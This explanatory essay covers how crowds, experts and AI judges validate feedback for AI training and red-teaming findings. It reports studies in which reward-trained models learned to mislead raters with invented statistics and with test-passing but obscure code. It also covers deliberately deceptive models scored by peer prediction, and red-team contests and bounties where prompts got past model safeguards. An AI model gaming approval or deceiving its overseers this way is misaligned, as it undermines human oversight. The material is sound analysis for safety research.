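| Questions | Reward model from judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. They learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people tried. The judges spent as long as before or slightly longer, so less effort on their part doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

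Adding judges wouldn't have helped with the questions, because a majority vote only reinforces a mistake that most people make.

In 2025, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the code for these experiments and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people. The models were also small and are now old, and the time limits were tight. But people do approve some wrong answers because the answers are persuasive, and there is a general reason to expect training to make such answers more common.

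### How training multiplies a shared mistake

If 5% of the validated clips on Common Voice are bad, the share stays at 5% however often people use the collection. A model trained on approval changes its answers in response to the errors. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 70% of the time, an obviously wrong one 25% of the time and a persuasive wrong one 5% of the time. Raters recognise the obvious mistakes but like the persuasive answers best of all, and the reward model learns this. Training can be imitated by letting the model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score:

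| Answers to choose from | Correct | Persuasive but wrong | Obviously wrong | Approved by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 5% | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 81% | 19% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 16 | 44% | 56% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
| 64 | 4% | 96% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

A little selection helps because it removes obvious mistakes. With more selection, almost every question ends up with a persuasive wrong answer, and accuracy collapses. Approval stays near 100%, so a developer who looked only at approval would see no reason to stop selecting.

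Real training is less extreme, since persuasive answers don't always beat correct ones and developers limit how far a model can drift from its starting point. But collecting more votes wouldn't prevent the problem, because extra votes cancel random mistakes but not mistakes that raters share. Developers therefore need to keep checking answers from the newly trained model. A dataset that was 95% accurate for the old model may contain little information about answers the old model rarely gave.

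### Which checks carry over

Two matching votes are enough for questions that almost anyone can answer, such as whether a message is spam or in the wrong language. OpenAssistant used votes for these questions.

For factual answers, requiring a source, as Wikipedia does, is more useful than adding another vote. A rater who had to quote a source for the two-week claim about rice would probably discover that it was wrong. This takes longer than clicking on the better answer, but the next person can check the source instead of repeating the guess. Gold items and skill weights would also help if the gold items included persuasive mistakes. Otherwise, the weights would favor raters who can spot only obvious ones.

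Expert-level tasks need evidence that doesn't depend on how convincing the answer is. For a program, that could be tests the model never saw in training. For a medical or legal answer, it usually means paying a specialist and giving them enough time. A prediction market where traders bet on the specialist's verdict could help choose what the specialist checks, but its prices would be of little use if the specialist never checked anything. Peer prediction is a poor fit, because raters who all prefer the longer answer would earn more than those who checked the facts.

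When people disagree about tone or values, an expert's judgment may be no more correct than anyone else's, so the project should keep each group's results separate.

### Three raters or targeted checks

Suppose a project has 1,000 answers to judge as acceptable or not. An ordinary rater's judgment costs $3 and is right 80% of the time, independently of other raters' judgments. An expert's judgment costs $9 and is right 95% of the time. Wen and colleagues paid roughly $3 for a correct judgment of an answer and $9 for a correct judgment of a program.

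If all the answers are easy, using three raters per answer costs $9,000 and leaves 104 wrong verdicts. Stopping when the first two agree gives the same verdicts for $6,960. Sending an answer to the expert whenever the first two raters disagree would cost $8,880 and leave 56 wrong verdicts, which is about $40 for each extra mistake avoided. Whether that is worth paying depends on the use, but the cheaper vote is probably good enough for most everyday comparisons.

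Now suppose 200 of the 1,000 answers are persuasive but wrong, and each ordinary rater approves them 70% of the time. In the last scheme below, one rater judges every answer and an expert judges 500 that are flagged as risky, for example because they make factual claims that are hard to check. The flagged answers include 180 of the 200 that are persuasive but wrong.

| Scheme | Cost | Wrong verdicts on 200 persuasive mistakes | Wrong verdicts on the other 800 |
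|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters | $9,000 | 157 | 83 |
| Fifteen raters | $45,000 | 190 | 3 |
| Two raters, expert if they disagree | $9,060 | 102 | 45 |
| One rater, expert on 500 flagged answers | $7,500 | 23 | 112 |

Fifteen raters cost five times as much as three and approve more persuasive mistakes. Sending an answer to an expert only when two raters disagree misses about half of these mistakes, because both raters approve them. Targeted checking leaves more errors on ordinary answers, but those errors are mostly random and so less dangerous in training.

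The flags don't have to be very accurate. If the project chose the 500 answers at random, it would still misjudge only 75 of the persuasive mistakes, compared with 157 for three raters. The price of an expert judgment matters more. Targeted checking costs more than three raters if each expert judgment costs more than $12, and a specialist who needs half an hour could easily charge $100, which would raise the total to $53,000. With a budget of $9,000, the project could afford only 60 expert checks after paying one ordinary rater per answer. It would do better to use them on the answers that the reward model scores highest, since training will produce more answers like those.

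## Checking crowdsourced red-teaming

If 100 people try to make a model behave harmfully and one succeeds, the 99 failures don't count against the discovery. This differs from labeling a photograph, where the most common answer is usually the best guess. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of finding a particular fault. If they work separately, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 63% with 100 people and 95% with 300. The chance that most of them find it is practically zero, so if the searchers decided by majority vote, they would nearly always judge the model safe.

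Validators are more useful after somebody has reported a fault, because they can check the report without repeating the search.

### Four checks on a finding

| Check | What the validator does | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reproduce? | Runs the same input again on the same version of the model | Almost anyone, or a program |
| Does it break a stated policy? | Compares the output with a written rule | Someone who knows the rules |
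| Is it new? | Compares the report with earlier ones | Someone who can see the earlier reports |
| Is it serious? | Judges what harm could follow | Often a specialist |

A project should record the four answers separately, because a report can pass one check and fail another. For example, a rude reply may be reproducible every time but harmless, and a very serious fault may already be on the company's list of known problems.

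Reproducing a fault can take many attempts, since a language model may answer the same input differently each time. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, a validator who tries once will probably miss it, and would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI (2026) requires a rate of at least 50% for safety bounty reports that an outsider's text can hijack a user's AI agent. Suppose a validator tests such a report with ten runs and accepts it after five or more failures. A fault with a true rate of 30% would pass 15% of the time, one at 50% would pass 62% of the time, and one at 70% would pass 95% of the time. Ten runs are therefore enough for clear cases but not for borderline ones.

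Four checks in a row can also discard many real findings. If each check wrongly rejects 10% of the real findings it receives, only 66% pass all four. Sending a rejected report back with a reason helps, because the finder can then add what was missing.

### How early programmes judged findings

The programmes of 2021 to 2024 tested models that are now old, so their success rates don't apply to current models. The programmes' methods of checking are still relevant.

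Findings are easiest to confirm when the question has a right answer. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform where people tried to write examples that a language model would get wrong but another person would get right. Other people then checked the examples that had fooled the model. The validated error rate, meaning confirmed errors as a share of all examples written, ranged from 33% to 44% across four tasks. It was highest for hate speech detection, for which the researchers trained analysts because they considered the task too complex for an ordinary crowd.

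*longhorns at DADC 2022* (2022) describes a contest on the same platform in which each team submitted 100 questions and the team with the highest validated error rate won. Errors that validators did not confirm did not count, and the limit on entries kept teams from submitting more questions than the validators could check.

It is much harder to confirm that an answer is harmful. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 American crowd workers to get Anthropic's models to behave badly. The workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 sampled attempts. The researchers deliberately didn't define "harmful". Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers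 reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the workers' ratings of their own attempts.

At the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. They had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 specific tasks set by the organisers, and seven judges scored the results, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, list 6,384 submissions and 2,702 acceptances. That is an acceptance rate of 42%, although the slides give it as 45.39%. If the judges shared the work equally, each scored 912 submissions.

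The organisers of the 2024 event asked for fewer, more thorough reports. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the event less flashy and more procedural than the previous year's hunt for one-off prompts. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people produced 200 reports on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In each report, participants had to argue that the model failed to behave as documented. A panel from the institute and its safety partner judged whether the flaw was significant, supported by the evidence, and inconsistent with the documentation.

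The panel began with the checks that took the least work and did a full review only if a report passed them. Most reports went back to their finders at the first stage, usually because they gave a single example of a known kind of failure. The software logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could run a prompt 50 times and show only the one bad result. This precaution was sensible, because spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

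The policy check works only if the developer has written down what the model is supposed to do. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The documentation seemed to allow this use, so the panel revised it to exclude legal advice, which warned users but didn't change the model.

### When validators don't recognise the harm

Adversarial Nibbler, a 2023 contest, asked people to find harmless-looking prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. It ran on Dynabench, where participants normally validate each other's entries. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) considered it unethical to make viewing disturbing images a condition of taking part. They hired 14 professional raters instead, and five of them judged each of the 1,518 submissions. The judgments took just over five minutes each, or more than 630 hours in total.

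| Type of harm | Images participants labelled this way | At least one rater | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 792 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 267 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 22 | 3 |

(A rater could choose a label that the participant hadn't, so the raters' totals are sometimes higher.)

A majority rule would keep most of the sexual images and almost none of the stereotypes. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people from different backgrounds recognise different stereotypes, and they note that the raters were probably less diverse than the participants. Some participants may also have seen stereotypes where there were none, and the votes aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

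*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a method from Google DeepMind, matches validators to the subject of the attack. In the study, 225 people attacked a chatbot in 8,360 conversations. Members of a gender or ethnic group judged the results of attacks concerning that group, medical professionals judged those about medical subjects, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs.

The researchers also had people outside the targeted group judge some of the conversations. Group members found a violation in 45% of cases and outsiders in 39%, according to the paper's table (its text gives 30% for outsiders). The difference was clear for hate speech, at 50% against 41%, but not for stereotypes. Without ground truth, these figures can't show that group members were more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues argue that group members' judgment should take priority anyway, because they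 are the people the output would hurt.

Two validators rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and explained their ratings. If the ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave a further judgment. These arbitrators usually weighed the arguments instead of picking a side. But validators could disagree about whether the model broke the rule without the case going to an arbitrator. This happened when one answered "probably broken" and the other "probably not broken", because those ratings are only one point apart.

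Agreement in STAR was moderate, at 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. Clearer instructions could settle some of the disagreement, such as whether a harmful stereotype in a fictional story breaks the rule.

Peers can agree much more than this. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 participants rated the harm in models' answers, and the researchers excluded the ratings participants gave to their own prompts. Alpha was 0.80 overall, but it ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 depending on the model. Participants most often disagreed over whether an answer was a complete refusal or a harmless reply, a distinction that makes little difference to safety. The 0.53 may be low partly because that model gave few harmful answers, since alpha, like kappa, can be low when most ratings fall in one category.

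### How many confirmations to require

Suppose a project receives 200 reports, of which 40 are genuine. Three validators judge each report, and each validator is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. An expert reads the reports they forward.

| Rule for passing a report on | Genuine reports passed | False reports passed | Reports for the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one approves | 40 | 78 | 118 |
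| At least two approve | 36 | 17 | 53 |
| All three approve | 20 | 1 | 21 |

(The counts are rounded, and the first rule loses a genuine report about once in three such batches.)

The majority rule saves the expert the most work without losing half the findings, but it discards four genuine findings. If any of those four could be dangerous, it is better to send the expert every report that at least one validator supports, which means reading 118 reports instead of 200. This rule also keeps findings like the stereotypes in Adversarial Nibbler, which only one rater in five may recognise.

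### Paying finders

A fixed prize per finding encourages people to submit many versions of the same thing. Ganguli and colleagues paid workers by the task, and some reused one sentence with different words filled in. The 2024 DEF CON panel introduced a $50 award for interesting single examples alongside a $500 award for systematic flaws. People could mass-produce small variants of attacks that hid the user's intent, so the panel stopped paying $50 for them after the first day.

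As a hypothetical example, if a variant takes ten minutes and the panel accepts half of them, submitting variants for $50 awards earns an average of $150 an hour. A systematic demonstration that takes ten hours and has an even chance of winning $500 earns an average of $25 an hour. Small awards can still encourage participants to continue. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected single examples, but kept going after winning some $50 awards and later won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues recommend recognising single examples but limiting how many can earn money.

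Adversarial Nibbler discouraged repetition through its scoring. A submission earned 0.2 points for each of its five raters who considered the prompt safe and the image unsafe. The organisers then multiplied a participant's total by a creativity score, which was higher for people whose prompts and failures were more varied. But a harm that only one rater recognised earned a fifth as many points as one that all five recognised.

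A prize for the first success removes the reward for duplicates. OpenAI's biology bounties do this by giving the full prize to the first person whose single prompt gets past the model's safeguards on every question in a fixed test. The second finder gets nothing, although an independent second discovery would be useful evidence that the fault is easy to find. The prize also has to be large, because competition lowers what each team can expect to earn. If ten equally capable teams compete for $25,000 and one is sure to win, each team's expected winnings are only $2,500.

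Paying by severity directs effort towards the worst faults, provided whoever rates severity is fair. The company usually does the rating, and it has a reason to rate a report as minor because it pays the bounty and the fault may embarrass it. An outside validator could check the company's ratings.

### The bounties of 2025 and 2026

In 2023, OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its bug bounty. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes its explanation that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI opened a public safety bounty in March 2026, but the rules still reflect that concern. Reports outside the listed categories need to show a direct path to user harm and a specific remedy. The programme doesn't pay people for getting a model to be rude or to repeat what a search engine would find. OpenAI staff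 assess the reports.

According to Quinn, the safety bounty paid up to $7,500 at launch, compared with up to $100,000 for ordinary security flaws. By November the maximum for security flaws had risen to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Someone who can find both kinds of flaw could therefore earn much more by looking for security flaws.

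Some public contests produce far more findings than people can check, so they have to leave much of the judging to software. In 2025, Andy Zou and colleagues described a contest where participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. If five people spent five minutes each on every success, as in Adversarial Nibbler, the checking would take more than 25,000 hours in total.

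Language models have also made it easier to write convincing reports of faults that don't exist. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its security bounty into a public scheme and a private one. McGregor and colleagues suggest filtering reports by the finder's track record, as the bounty platform Bugcrowd does for its commercial clients. This saves work, but a newcomer with a real finding may have to wait longer.

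### Paying people to confirm

Bounty programmes usually pay people to find problems and have staff confirm them. A programme could also pay other red-teamers to check reports, as long as it paid the same fee whatever they decided. If they were paid only for confirming reports, they would tend to approve everything. Paying them for agreeing with each other, as UMA does, would discourage them from confirming unusual harms.

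A flat fee doesn't reward careful work, so the programme would need to mix in gold items, such as old reports already known to be genuine or false. For the reproduction check, it could also ask for a log of the runs and repeat a few.

The finder might still bribe the validator. Suppose a false report would earn the finder $500 if confirmed, and the finder offers the validator $100 to confirm it. If the programme rechecks one report in ten, and a corrupt validator keeps the bribe even when caught, the penalty has to exceed $1,000 to make the bribe unprofitable. The threat of exclusion would therefore deter a validator who earns $10 per report only if they expected to check more than 100 further reports. Random assignment helps because the finder doesn't know whom to bribe.

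### Confidential subjects and scarce experts

An open crowd can't check a report that contains instructions for making a weapon, because showing it to the crowd would spread the instructions. In July 2025, OpenAI therefore limited a bounty on biological and chemical risks to invited experts and approved applicants, who had to keep all prompts, answers and findings confidential (OpenAI, 2025). The company prepared ten questions and offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions and similar conditions.

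A fixed list of questions simplifies the checking. The company has already decided that answering them would be a serious breach of its policy, so the judges mainly have to determine whether the prompt works and whether the answers are correct. But the test doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to include, and confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking whether the company rejected a valid finding.

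Few people can judge whether an answer about weapons or drugs is dangerous. An answer that sounds alarming may be useless, and one that looks like routine chemistry may be dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether their crowd workers had the expertise to evaluate these answers. The 2024 DEF CON panel could consult legal and other specialists on the spot, but McGregor and colleagues think it was able to judge the reports partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and sent in similar reports. They advise developers who can't judge reports about a particular use to consider prohibiting that use and having the model refuse it.

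Checking can also be distressing. Ganguli and colleagues warned reviewers about each conversation and let them skip it after a short preview. This protects reviewers, but the worst conversations may take the longest to get reviewed.

### Findings that expire

A finding applies to a particular version of a model. Suppose a company updates its model every week, and each update has a 20% chance of removing a given fault. If a validator checks the report four weeks later, there is only a 41% chance that the fault is still present. If the validator can't reproduce the fault, the report may have been false, or an update may have fixed it.

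To tell these apart, validators need the original logs and access to the version the finder tested, with the same settings. While processing reports in 2024, McGregor and colleagues discovered that the event's safety filter was set up more permissively than they had expected. Some of the reported failures therefore reflected how the organisers had connected the filter to the model.

Bounties expire in the same way. OpenAI (2025) opened a new biology round for GPT-5 weeks after the July one. OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and said that only GPT-5.6 would remain in scope after 27 July. Old findings are still worth keeping as tests for later models, because faults can return. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing new models on the examples from every round so far.

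### Open crowds and vetted groups

An open crowd has more people searching and a wider range of experience, including knowledge of languages and local stereotypes that a company's staff may lack. It also submits more duplicate and false reports, and it can't handle dangerous material. A vetted group can work on confidential subjects and usually writes better reports. But it is small, and if the company chooses people with similar training, they may all overlook the same fault. Members who hope to be invited back may also hesitate to challenge the company's verdicts.

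For most subjects, a project can let anyone search for flaws, have peers reproduce the reports, and send the plausible ones to a vetted group that judges novelty and severity. For biological weapons and similar subjects, the vetted group has to do all three steps. In that case, it should include people the company didn't choose, who have the right to see rejected reports.

A group that sees only one company's reports will have difficulty judging whether a finding is new. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that a failure in one model may also occur in others, and proposes coordination centres that receive reports in a standard format and forward them to the developers and agencies concerned. Such a centre could recognise when a reported failure had already been found in a competitor's model. For the most dangerous findings, this would be possible only if confidentiality agreements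 allowed companies to share their reports with the centre.

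## AI models as validators

In the earlier costing example, 1,000 judgments by ordinary raters cost $3,000. A language model can make the same number for a few dollars. Kota puts the cost of one program that checks UMA's questions at about half a cent per question. Models could relieve the shortage of human validators if their judgments were good enough. The obvious method is to have a model, called a model judge, grade each answer. But the answers that most need checking come from the strongest models, and a weaker judge may miss their mistakes or favour their most persuasive falsehoods.

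### Peer prediction between models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give the weak model an easier task. It doesn't grade an answer, but estimates what another model will answer. The method adapts the peer prediction rules for people and works as follows:

1. Several models, the participants, answer a question separately.
2. A small model, the expert, receives three earlier questions with the participants' answers, which show how those answers tend to relate.
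3. Software reads off the probability that the expert assigns to participant B's actual answer, first without participant A's answer and then with it.
4. A's score is log P(B's answer given A's answer) − log P(B's answer).
5. The software repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and combines the scores.

Suppose A and B are asked how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and B answers "a few days". Without seeing A's answer, the expert gives B's answer a probability of 20%. If A also answered "a few days" and seeing this raises the probability to 60%, A scores ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10. If A answered "two weeks" and the probability falls to 10%, A scores ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69. The expert has to predict one answer from the other, which doesn't require any knowledge of rice.

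Qiu and colleagues prove that this rule also has a truthful equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. Averaged over many questions, the score measures how much information one answer carries about another, and distorting an answer can't add information.

The proof assumes that all participants and experts assign the same probabilities to every combination of answers. The researchers call this unrealistic, since models can learn from different data. Their second theorem allows beliefs to differ within limits, and shows that nobody can gain much by lying if there are enough participants and experts. Suppose, for example, that there are four possible answers, the theorem's two measures of variation add up to 4, and we want a 95% chance that nobody can gain more than 0.5 points by lying. The formula then requires 574 participants and 574 experts. For free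 text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires more than 600,000 of each. The experiments used only a handful, so their results have to be judged without the theorem's guarantee.

### Repairing a deceptive model

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They first damaged a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size) by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then scored answers from four copies of Llama, one of which they had told to deceive. The expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Finally, they trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs.

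Training with peer prediction restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. Training on a model judge's grades worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. But peer prediction training hardly changed an undamaged Llama, so the experiment shows that the method can undo deliberate damage but doesn't show that it can make an ordinary model more truthful.

Another set of experiments tested whether the scores could distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's grades were worse than guessing. Peer prediction did well even when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. According to the researchers, an expert that can solve the question gains little from seeing another answer. A weak expert relies on that answer, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and gets a lower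 score.

The pattern has exceptions. Among models that are now old, an expert with 0.36 billion parameters scored the honest participant higher on 80% of questions when the participants had 3 billion parameters. An expert with 3 billion parameters did so on only 44% of questions when the participants had 7 billion.

Detecting deception is also different from detecting mistakes. For individual answers, the correlation between peer prediction scores and correctness was 0.19 with an expert model of 0.5 billion parameters, −0.04 with 3 billion and −0.16 with 7 billion. Grades from a judge model with 7 billion parameters had a higher correlation with correctness, at 0.24. Averaging by subject gave higher correlations for some subjects, such as 0.80 for mathematics, but only 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

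### When participants share a mistake

Under the theorem, a participant is rewarded for giving its own answer, right or wrong. Suppose most models learned from the same faulty web page that rice keeps for two weeks. In the example above, "two weeks" would then score 1.10 and "a few days" would score −0.69. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed participant can still help the expert, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. But the expert would have to infer the common mistake from a correct answer, which may be too hard for a very small model.

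Deception by several participants at once causes similar problems. In one test with four participants, the honest ones scored higher when only one was deceptive, but the deceptive ones scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, the honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. In that test, a participant generally scored higher by being honest than by joining the deception, whatever the others did. The method also worked with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three different families, so it doesn't merely reward similarity to the majority.

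The theorems don't cover collusion, and they don't show that training will reach the honest equilibrium. Participants who all reversed their answers would earn the same scores, as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Training starts from the models' existing behavior and changes it gradually, so it could settle on a shared mistake if no small change raised their scores. The Llama experiment couldn't test this because it used a fixed set of answers, whereas participants in a real system might keep adapting to each other.

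### Panels of model judges

AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Errors in the answer key can't explain much of this, since at least one of the 15 models matched the key on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest dataset covered 349 models, found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

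Models make similar errors in forecasting too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. Three such models count as about 1.2 independent ones under the formula for effective votes given at the start.

A majority vote therefore adds little to the best model in a panel, and can be much worse. The first three rows below come from Kohli's panel:

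| Task | Models | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another, first dataset | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| The same task, second dataset | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Which of two explanations fits | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Outcomes of Kalshi markets | 3 | 82.4% | 82.9% |

This comparison is slightly unfair to panels, because without some ground truth nobody knows which model is best. But a few hundred gold items could often be enough to identify a clearly better model, and would cost less than running a large panel indefinitely.

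Stronger judges still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. Each judge was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Ten older, openly available judges had less correlated errors but were much less accurate.

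Some of the 0.56 may come from wrong labels in the test. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge independently errs on 4% of pairs. Each judge would appear 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46, because judges who answer correctly are all marked wrong when the label is wrong. A few wrong labels matter more when the judges are stronger. Before concluding that strong judges share a blind spot, a project should have people re-examine the pairs on which all the judges disagree with the label.

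Mixing strong and weak judges increases independence more than accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six strong ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% with no other judges. On a second test, which covered safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

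### Settling disputed markets

Polymarket's disputes seem well suited to a model judge, since the UMA votes that settle them are slow and some voters have bets of their own. Wen and colleagues gave five models the rules of 259 disputed Polymarket questions and had them search the web for information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered each question three times, and the researchers used its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final settlement on 232 questions (89.58%), Qwen Max on 231 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 228. The weakest model matched it on 185.

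The study treats UMA's result as the truth, but a vote can be wrong. In the Ukraine minerals market, a model that correctly found no agreement would have been marked wrong. In the suit market, there was arguably no right answer. If UMA was right on 95% of the 259 questions, a model that matched it 89.58% of the time could have been right on about 85% to 95% of them. Models also use the same news reports and public arguments as the voters, so they could repeat the voters' mistakes.

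Many of the questions may also have been easy. Wen and colleagues included every market that had at least one dispute and a final settlement. Some of these probably needed a corrected proposal but no vote. A better test would use only the questions that went to a vote and have independent reviewers settle them from the evidence.

Kota's test had a firmer answer key, because Kalshi's staff had settled the 1,189 questions it used. Three models received the same search results for each question. A vote weighted by the models' stated confidence was right 83.4% of the time, only one percentage point better than the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, a simple majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

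Kota also had the models read each other's reasoning and answer again. Accuracy in this version was only 76%, which Kota blames on confident models persuading others to adopt their mistakes. The counts don't support that explanation, because the models changed just 88 answers after the discussion, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. They must already have been less accurate before the discussion, perhaps because this version used different instructions. The experiment is better evidence that discussion didn't help than that it did harm.

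Agreement was still useful for deciding which questions needed a person. When all three models agreed and their average confidence was high, which happened on 47% of questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. Kota proposes sending all questions except those in the first group to people. The experiment can't show how often those people would be right, because it used Kalshi's own decisions as the answer key.

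### Helping human raters

The clearest evidence that people and a model together can outperform either alone comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested fact-checking on 1,918 factual sentences written by Gemini models. Their AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed. Sentences with a confidence of 62% or lower went to people recruited online.

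| Who judged the sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging low-confidence cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People judged only 280 sentences in the combined system. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and unaided people 71.3%, so people improved the result even though they were less accurate than the AI overall. The final row implies that access to the AI's evidence raised their accuracy to about 85%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences.

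The kind of help people received mattered as much as whether they had help. When the screen showed the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. As people gained practice, however, the benefit faded until even this evidence stopped helping, and assistance that steered them more strongly toward an answer made them less accurate. A project would therefore have to keep measuring whether its assistant helps.

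An assistant can also point out flaws in an answer. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques of computer code. It found more bugs than the people they had hired to review the code. People working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone, but reported fewer that didn't exist. This can save a lot of time, because someone has to investigate every false alarm.

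### Community Notes written by AI

X lets AI models write notes on misleading posts and has people check them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed this arrangement, in which people and models would both write notes but only people would rate them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025 and still uses the bridging rule to choose which notes appear.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X decides whether an AI writer may submit notes, and how many. X first checks 50 trial notes for working links, abuse and opinionated wording. The writer's daily limit then depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its recent notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. This discourages writers from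 sending volunteers large numbers of poor notes.

X's own program produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026 but used 22% of the ratings. It needs fewer ratings because it chooses posts that seem likely to get a helpful note and deletes its own notes when early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people.

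Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's owner, describe the AI notes as an addition to human ones. The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the program's first year. But if X's program still wrote 52% of the helpful notes at the end of that year, everyone else was writing about 11% fewer helpful notes than before. AI notes may have replaced some human notes, or people may have been leaving for other reasons.

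Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human notes on a 100-point scale. The advantage was similar on the left but only about one point on the right. X still showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13%) than of the human notes (18%), partly because AI writers got access to posts later and their notes collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes earned higher helpfulness scores.

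These results show that people like the AI notes, but not that the notes are accurate. X's program learned from past ratings what people find helpful, so it could also learn to write convincing mistakes, as a chatbot can when it is trained with a flawed reward model. Regular expert checks of a random sample would show whether accuracy was rising with approval.

Closer collaboration between people and AI has worked less well so far. In February 2026, X introduced notes that an AI drafts and then revises in response to people's ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes. Feedback improved them, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. These rates aren't fully comparable, because every revision counts as a new note and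 most of the posts had attracted no other notes.

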